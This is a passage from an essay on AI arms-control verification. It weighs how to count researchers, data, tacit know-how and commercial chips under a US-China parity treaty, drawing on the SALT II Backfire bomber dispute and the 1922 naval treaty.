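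### Which country a researcher belongs to

More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the main AI conference, according to the Hindustan Times. That figure does not show where they work. An older study, the *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* by the American think tank MacroPolo, sorted authors at the 2022 conference by where they took their first degree and by where they worked:

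| Group and definition | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 per cent, by first degree | 18% | 47% |
| Top 20 per cent, by workplace | 42% | 28% |
| Top 2 per cent, by first degree | 28% | 26% |
| Top 2 per cent, by workplace | 57% | 12% |

China was far ahead on the first definition and far behind on the last. Its share by workplace had risen from 11 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in the wider group, so it is probably higher now. Conference papers are also a poor guide to the leading American companies, which publish much less than they used to, so a researcher who joins one may drop out of the count just as their work becomes most important.

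Other measures also favor different countries. The AI Futures Project notes that China awards about twice as many doctorates in science and engineering as the United States, although American companies recruit worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for living costs, which may help explain why most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay.

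Under a cap on researchers, Washington would want to count them by where they earned their first degree, and Beijing by where they work, because each would want to keep its own total low. Counting by workplace is more sensible, since a government can't use the skills of someone who works for its rival. But researchers can change employers or countries much faster than a state can build a chip factory. To enforce a limit, each government would have to restrict whom researchers may work for.

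### When software does the research

A head count also becomes a less useful measure as AI does more of the work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code added to its software in May. In a September post, the company said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the second.

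If AI does a share *s* of the work and people do the rest at their usual pace, then:

work per researcher, relative to no AI = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

A share of 26 per cent would make each researcher equivalent to 1.35 researchers working without AI, and a share of 80 per cent would make each equivalent to five. Neither number is a reliable conversion, because writing code is only part of research and a model that leads a project still takes up its supervisor's time. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", again by its own measurements, but Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed had needed human intervention. Two states with 5,000 researchers each might therefore have quite different amounts of research labour, and neither could check the other's conversion factor.

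More researchers, human or artificial, may also add less than expected, because they have to share the same chips for their experiments. The AI Futures Project modelled a company whose research staff grew a thousandfold, with each AI researcher as good as the best humans, and found that progress became only 25 times as fast. It concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent "barely even registers".

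That conclusion seems too strong. The simplest curve that fits the project's figure is:

speed of progress = (relative number of researchers)^0.47

On this curve, twice as many researchers would make progress about 1.4 times as fast, and four times as many would make progress 1.9 times as fast. These gains are much smaller than what a tenfold advantage in chips might bring, but they would matter a good deal between two states with equal chips. The curve is a rough guide, since the real effect could be larger or smaller when there are few researchers.

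### Why the volume of data says little

*Two Loops* (Luong 2026) compares the largest known training sets of 2025. Nvidia trained its Cosmos model on 9,000 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion, a ratio of 250 to 1. Luong calls the Nvidia figure an outlier. Cosmos was trained on video and Qwen3-Max is a language model, so the ratio is almost no evidence of which country has better data.

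Even a count of text alone would be misleading. Developers in both countries can copy most of the public internet, so the same pages would appear in both totals. The Hindustan Times reports that they have already used most of it. A small amount of the right text can also be more useful than a large amount of ordinary text. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek's R1 can be distilled into another model with about four billion tokens of R1's output, less than 0.03 per cent of the amount of text DeepSeek used to train V3.

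Conversations with users can show a developer where its model fails, but a model's popularity is a poor measure of how many conversations its developer collects. Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, in August 2025. But a company that downloads a model can run it on its own computers, where the developer can't see the conversations. China's data security law also restricts what data large apps such as WeChat can share with other developers.

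Industrial data may be China's best claim to an advantage. Luong argues that its factories will use cheap open models, collect data in the process and use it to improve the models. One factory in Guangdong used data from its cameras to cut equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and save more than a million yuan ($140,000) a year. This is good evidence that data can improve a factory, but weaker evidence of a national advantage, because readings from one production line may be useless on another. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered".

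China has gone further than any other country in giving data an official value. Rules issued in 2023 let companies list some of their data as an asset in their accounts. The parties to a treaty could add up those entries, but accounts generally record what an asset cost, which may have little to do with how much the data would improve a model.

Training environments are the hardest kind of data to value. They are practice tasks with automatic scoring, which developers use for reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a method that DeepSeek devised, a model attempts a task several times and learns from the differences between its scores. If every attempt gets the same score, it learns nothing. With eight attempts, each of which either passes or fails:

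| Chance of passing each time | Chance that all eight results are the same |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 92% |

The same set of tasks could therefore be very useful to a follower whose model passes half the time and nearly useless to a leader whose model almost always passes, so counting tasks could not produce a fair figure for both states.

### Know-how that nobody writes down

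Some of what engineers know is tacit, meaning they learn it through practice and can't fully put it into words. The classic study of this in weapons design is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They interviewed American bomb designers, who said their computer programs only approximated a real explosion and that it took years of working beside experienced colleagues to learn when to trust the programs. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if states stopped designing and testing weapons for long enough, they could lose the skill and have to reinvent it.

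The history of nuclear weapons partly supports them. The Soviet Union obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but needed four more years to test a copy. Britain took almost six years to test a bomb after deciding to build one, although some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. But much of that time was spent producing plutonium, which takes factories as well as skill. In an American experiment in the 1960s, three young physicists with no weapons experience used public sources to design a bomb that experts judged workable.

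Training a large model also depends partly on know-how. Thousands of chips run together for weeks, some of them fail, and engineers must keep the run going without losing work. Luong lists this kind of know-how among the trade secrets that American companies guard. According to the AI Futures Project, companies also pay very large sums to hire their rivals' researchers and then question them about methods. This suggests that papers and stolen files don't contain everything the companies need.

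But AI know-how seems to spread much faster than bomb design did. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it, although little about it was public. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Epoch AI, which describes both cases, suggests that merely knowing something is possible encourages others to try. AI engineers can also record and test their methods more easily than bomb designers could. They write much of their method as code, which anyone who obtains it can run, and they can test an idea on a small model in days.

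Tacit knowledge is therefore more likely to give a state months of advantage than decades. It could matter more under a treaty that banned large training runs, such as the draft by Scher and colleagues. Engineers who had not managed such a run for ten years might have lost much of the skill, and a state that had never carried one out would have had no chance to learn it. If the treaty then collapsed, a count of chips would not show which state could restart faster.

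### Computing as a stand-in for the rest

Negotiators could reply that they don't need to count researchers, data or know-how, because none of the three is much use without computing. Human researchers need chips to test their ideas, AI systems that do research need chips to run, and developers need chips to train models on data. The AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on computing as on staff. Epoch AI thinks computing is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the leading edge, and doubts that a company with a tenth as much could make up the difference through greater efficiency.

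The argument is persuasive while the United States has several times as much computing as China, but a parity treaty would weaken it. If both states had the same number of chips, the one with better researchers and data would have the advantage, much as equal tonnage favoured the navy with better-trained crews. Each government could then claim that its rival was ahead in these uncounted inputs and ask for more chips to compensate.

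Computing power is also a poor proxy for industrial data. Luong points out that a factory can use a small model on ordinary hardware to inspect its products, and can collect more data as it does so. A state could therefore gain a large advantage in industrial data with very few of the chips a treaty would count.

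## The Backfire bomber and commercial AI computing as borderline cases

A treaty that counts chips must also specify which ones to count, because a shop, a hospital or an army can use the same processor. The SALT II negotiators had this problem with a Soviet bomber, the Tupolev Tu-22M, which NATO called the Backfire. They argued about it for more than four years and then left it out of the total.

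### The range of the Backfire

The Backfire was a twin-engined bomber that could fly at more than twice the speed of sound. Croker (1980), in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, rates it the best Soviet aircraft for low-level strikes on Western Europe and ships. The Soviet navy had about half the Backfires, and the long-range air force had the rest. Moscow called the aircraft a medium bomber for regional use. American officials mostly agreed that this was its main job, but they disagreed about whether it could also attack the United States, and whether that would make it a heavy bomber under the treaty.

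In a 1972 intelligence estimate, quoted in MiGFlug's *The Bomber That Won by Being Good Enough*, every American agency except the Air Force thought the Backfire best suited to targets in Europe and Asia. Early analysis suggested a range of 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles (about 8,800 to 9,600 kilometres). The first version fell short of that, and a redesigned one did better. After several more years of studies, the CIA's range estimate was still substantially lower than the Defense Intelligence Agency's.

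The difference mattered because the Backfire's range was close to the minimum needed to attack the United States and land in Cuba. A flight from Murmansk over New York to Havana is about 8,600 kilometres. A Backfire with a range of 8,800 kilometres could just manage it, while one with a fifth less range would run out of fuel about 600 kilometres after New York. Neither could get home. The studies agreed only that the Backfire could probably cross the United States at high altitude and land in a third country. It also had a probe for refuelling in flight, so Croker thought the arguments over range were basically worthless.

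Officials on the Pentagon's SALT task force called the Backfire "the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber". The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to count it because of its capabilities, whatever Moscow intended. The State Department and the arms control agency thought the bomber's deployment showed its purpose.

### The written assurance of 1979

The 1974 Vladivostok summit left open whether the Backfire and American cruise missiles counted toward the agreed totals, according to the Reagan Library. Kissinger told reporters right after the summit that the Backfire would not count, then told senators that the question was still open.

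Moscow had a strong reason to keep the Backfire out of the treaty's count. In June 1979 the Soviet Union declared 1,398 land-based launchers, 950 submarine launchers and 156 heavy bombers, according to the treaty documents published by the Federation of American Scientists (1979). It already had to cut this total of 2,504 by 254, because the ceiling was to fall to 2,250 in 1981. American senators expected it to build up to 400 Backfires, and counting all 400 would have raised the cut to 654.

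Washington had its own reasons not to insist on counting the Backfire. If the Backfire counted, Moscow would again demand that American aircraft in Europe count too. The United States also had about 75 FB-111s, medium bombers that were not included in the total.

In January 1976 Kissinger offered Brezhnev two compromises. One would have exempted the 120 Backfires already built and counted all later ones. The other would have capped the force at 275 until 1982. Brezhnev refused both. He had given Ford his personal word that the Soviet Union could not use the aircraft against the United States, and he came to regard the demand for a limit as an insult.

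On 16 June 1979, in Vienna, Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that was separate from the treaty. It described the Backfire as a medium bomber and promised that the Soviet Union would not:

- increase its radius of action so that it could strike the United States
- give it that ability in any other way, including by refuelling in flight
- build it any faster than at present.

The statement gave no figure for the present rate. Carter asked for confirmation that it was 30 a year, and Gromyko refused to answer. Brezhnev confirmed the number the next day, after a sharp exchange. Carter replied that the United States considered these commitments essential to the treaty. His government had already reserved the right to build a comparable bomber.

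### The Backfire in the Senate and in START I

Opponents of SALT II found the Backfire very useful because an uncounted bomber that might reach New York was easier to explain to voters than most of the treaty. In a draft report, senators on the Armed Services Committee called the Soviet statement false because it promised not to give the aircraft an ability it already had. A House panel said that limits applying only in peacetime were irrelevant, "if not patently ridiculous", and estimated that 400 Backfires would add 25 to 30 per cent to the explosive power the Soviet Union could deliver.

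The critics were right about the range and the refuelling, since a crew could ignore both promises on the first day of a war. The limit on production was more useful. It let the Soviet Union build about 195 more Backfires before the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1985, roughly as many as it had planned. But the House panel itself reported that the Soviet Union had greatly expanded its capacity to build them, and the limit barred it from using that extra capacity. Even so, Senator Carl Levin, who supported the treaty, wondered whether exceeding the limit slightly, by building 31 or 32 aircraft in a year, would be grounds for abandoning the treaty.

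The Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted to make ratification conditional on Soviet agreement that the statement was legally binding. It rejected an amendment that would have counted each Backfire as three-quarters of a heavy bomber and each FB-111 as half. Counting 400 Backfires and 75 FB-111s this way would have added 300 to the Soviet total and about 38 to the American one. The amendment resembled the naval yardstick on a smaller scale, and Moscow would almost certainly have rejected the treaty over it.

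Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty in January 1980 because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to the Aerospace Corporation. Croker says Carter already lacked the votes in November. He considered the Backfire a minor military issue that had become a political symbol, so it probably added to the treaty's troubles without causing them.

START I kept the same arrangement in 1991. It defined a heavy bomber partly by a range of more than 8,000 kilometres, which the Backfire might have met on the early American estimates. Moscow instead declared separately that it would have no more than 300 Backfires in its air force and 200 in its navy, and would not give them intercontinental range. Capping the number of aircraft was better than capping yearly production, because bombers at their bases were easier to count by satellite than deliveries from a factory.

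### Merchant ships with strengthened decks

The naval negotiators of 1922 had dealt with borderline ships differently. A fast passenger liner with guns could serve as a cruiser, but no government would have let its merchant fleet count towards a naval limit. Article XIV of the Washington Treaty therefore banned peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, except for strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches.

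The rule left merchant ships out of the total but limited how dangerous they could become at short notice. Bolting on a gun is fairly quick, but strengthening a deck takes time in a shipyard. Britain armed its liners in 1939, but they were weak warships. The *Jervis Bay*, with old 6-inch guns, had no chance in 1940 against a German ship with 11-inch guns.

Governments could still prepare other ships. In the mid-1930s Japan designed naval support ships for easy conversion and later turned two of them into the aircraft carriers Shoho and Zuiho.

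### Which chips are borderline

The Backfire was a military aircraft, but most AI chips belong to companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies owned 80 per cent of the computing power in its dataset in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019. Their customers include governments. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A rented chip can run work for a retailer in the morning and a weapons laboratory in the afternoon without any physical change.

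Most existing proposals draw the line by size and ignore the purpose. Scher and colleagues found no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their draft treaty covers any large enough cluster that could train or run AI. Koopmanschap and Barten list speed limits from two other proposals, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). Ansari describes an American executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, that covered clusters above 10^20 operations per second if their connections were also faster than 100 gigabits per second. At 10^15 operations per second for each H100, the limits are roughly:

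| Rule | Reporting, monitoring or licence above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| American order of 2023 | 100,000 H100s | None |

The lowest limit would cover many university clusters, and the highest would cover only the largest data centres. These rules determine which clusters a government should watch. A parity treaty would also have to specify whether a watched cluster counts toward a state's total.

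Cloud services are the largest borderline category, because the chips' owner and user are different. Ansari describes proposals for cloud companies to check who their customers are, add up the chip-hours each one uses and warn when a customer approaches a limit, without looking at its data or code. Negotiators could use these records to count chips by customer, but an army could rent through a front company, so counting by owner would be safer.

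Gaming and workstation processors are slower than AI chips but can do the same work. Koopmanschap and Barten leave these processors out of their analysis, though they warn that new training methods may make such hardware more useful. Scher and colleagues include any hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has about a third of an H100's total processing performance, so 48 of them in one room would reach the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Leaving such cards out could distort a parity count. Chinese firms have reportedly bought a million or more this year. If each has a total processing performance just under 4,800, the main American export limit, together they add about 300,000 H100-equivalents on paper, nearly a sixth of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025.

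Older chips are easier to handle because a count in H100-equivalents already discounts them. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, counts as about a third of an H100. Deciding when a chip stops counting is harder. Scher and colleagues would count broken and retired chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction, much as START I counted empty silos.

Scientific supercomputers would fall under the same draft, which lists "every supercomputer" among its examples. El Capitan, at an American nuclear weapons laboratory in California, has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. It mainly simulates nuclear weapons, but it could also train AI. The United States would find it very hard to let Chinese inspectors check which it was doing.

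A count also needs a lower limit to exclude the chips in phones and cars. The AI processor in Apple's A17 Pro phone chip performs 35 trillion operations per second, or about 1.8 per cent of an H100's speed. A hundred million such phones would equal 1.8 million H100s, about as much as China's estimated total stock, yet nobody could train a leading model on them over mobile connections. The draft treaty's definition covers chips that are in the same place as well as those on a fast network. Read literally, it might apply to a warehouse with about 900 of these phones, so negotiators would need to write an exemption.

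### A ratio with and without commercial chips

Suppose State A has ten million H100-equivalents, of which companies own 9.5 million and the government 500,000. State B has one million, of which companies own 600,000 and the government 400,000. The ratio depends heavily on how much a commercial chip counts for:

| Commercial chips count at | State A | State B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 to 1 |
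| 50% | 5,250,000 | 700,000 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 0% | 500,000 | 400,000 | 1.25 to 1 |

The two states are close to parity if commercial chips are excluded. But if each government took control of a tenth of its companies' chips in a crisis, the ratio would rise to 3.2 to 1.

The discount changes the ratio only because companies own a larger share of the chips in State A, so both sides would argue about what "commercial" means. China Telecom, for example, is state-owned but sells cloud services to ordinary businesses. If State B moved 200,000 government chips to a company like that, its total under the last rule would fall by half, and it could then buy 200,000 more chips under a cap.

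### Four ways to treat a borderline chip

Negotiators have dealt with borderline weapons in at least four ways, and each would give AI inspectors a different job:

| Treatment | Treaty model | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything | SALT II's rule for the two missile fields in Ukraine | How many chips exist |
| Exclude by declared purpose | Soviet claims about naval infantry under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces | What each exempt chip is doing |
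| Exclude by visible difference | Tankers in SALT II, merchant ships in 1922 | Cables, switches and other hardware |
| Leave out, but limit growth | The Backfire | How many chips companies add |

Counting all AI chips is the simplest rule, and it accounts for how quickly a chip can be switched from one use to another. But under equal caps, American companies would have to give up the most chips, including many used by shops and hospitals.

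Excluding chips by declared purpose would spare the hospitals but invite evasion, as happened when the Soviet Union moved equipment to its naval infantry. Scher and colleagues' draft allows a similar exception with closer supervision, letting a technical body approve larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. That body could review a few hundred projects, but hardly millions of cloud customers.

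A visible difference, such as permanently slow connections between chips, is much easier to check. But while a tanker aircraft without bomb-bay doors can't drop bombs, chips that can't train a large model can still run thousands of copies of one that finds flaws in a rival's networks. The exemption would therefore fit better in a treaty that limits training than in one that limits all computing.

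The Backfire solution would leave commercial chips outside the total and use a side assurance to limit how fast companies could add them. It would probably be the easiest to sign, since neither state would have to give up anything it has. But 400 Backfires would have equalled about 18 per cent of the Soviet ceiling, while commercial chips make up 95 per cent of State A's stock, so the side assurance would matter more than the treaty.

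The form of the growth limit would also matter. If companies in both states could add 20 per cent a year, State A could add 1.9 million H100-equivalents in the first year and State B 120,000. If each could add 500,000 a year instead, State A would have 12 million in all after four years and State B three million, and the ratio would have fallen from 10:1 to 4:1.

Whichever treatment they chose, the two states would keep meeting new borderline chips. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT II Text*, the parties agreed to decide case by case which future bombers were heavy, using criteria to be settled in a standing commission. A commission for chips would be much busier, because Nvidia releases new models about every year. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body immediately change the cluster size the rules cover in an emergency, but the change would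 lapse after 30 days unless both Washington and Beijing approved it. A state that had just filled its data centres with chips below the old limit would have good reason to refuse approval.
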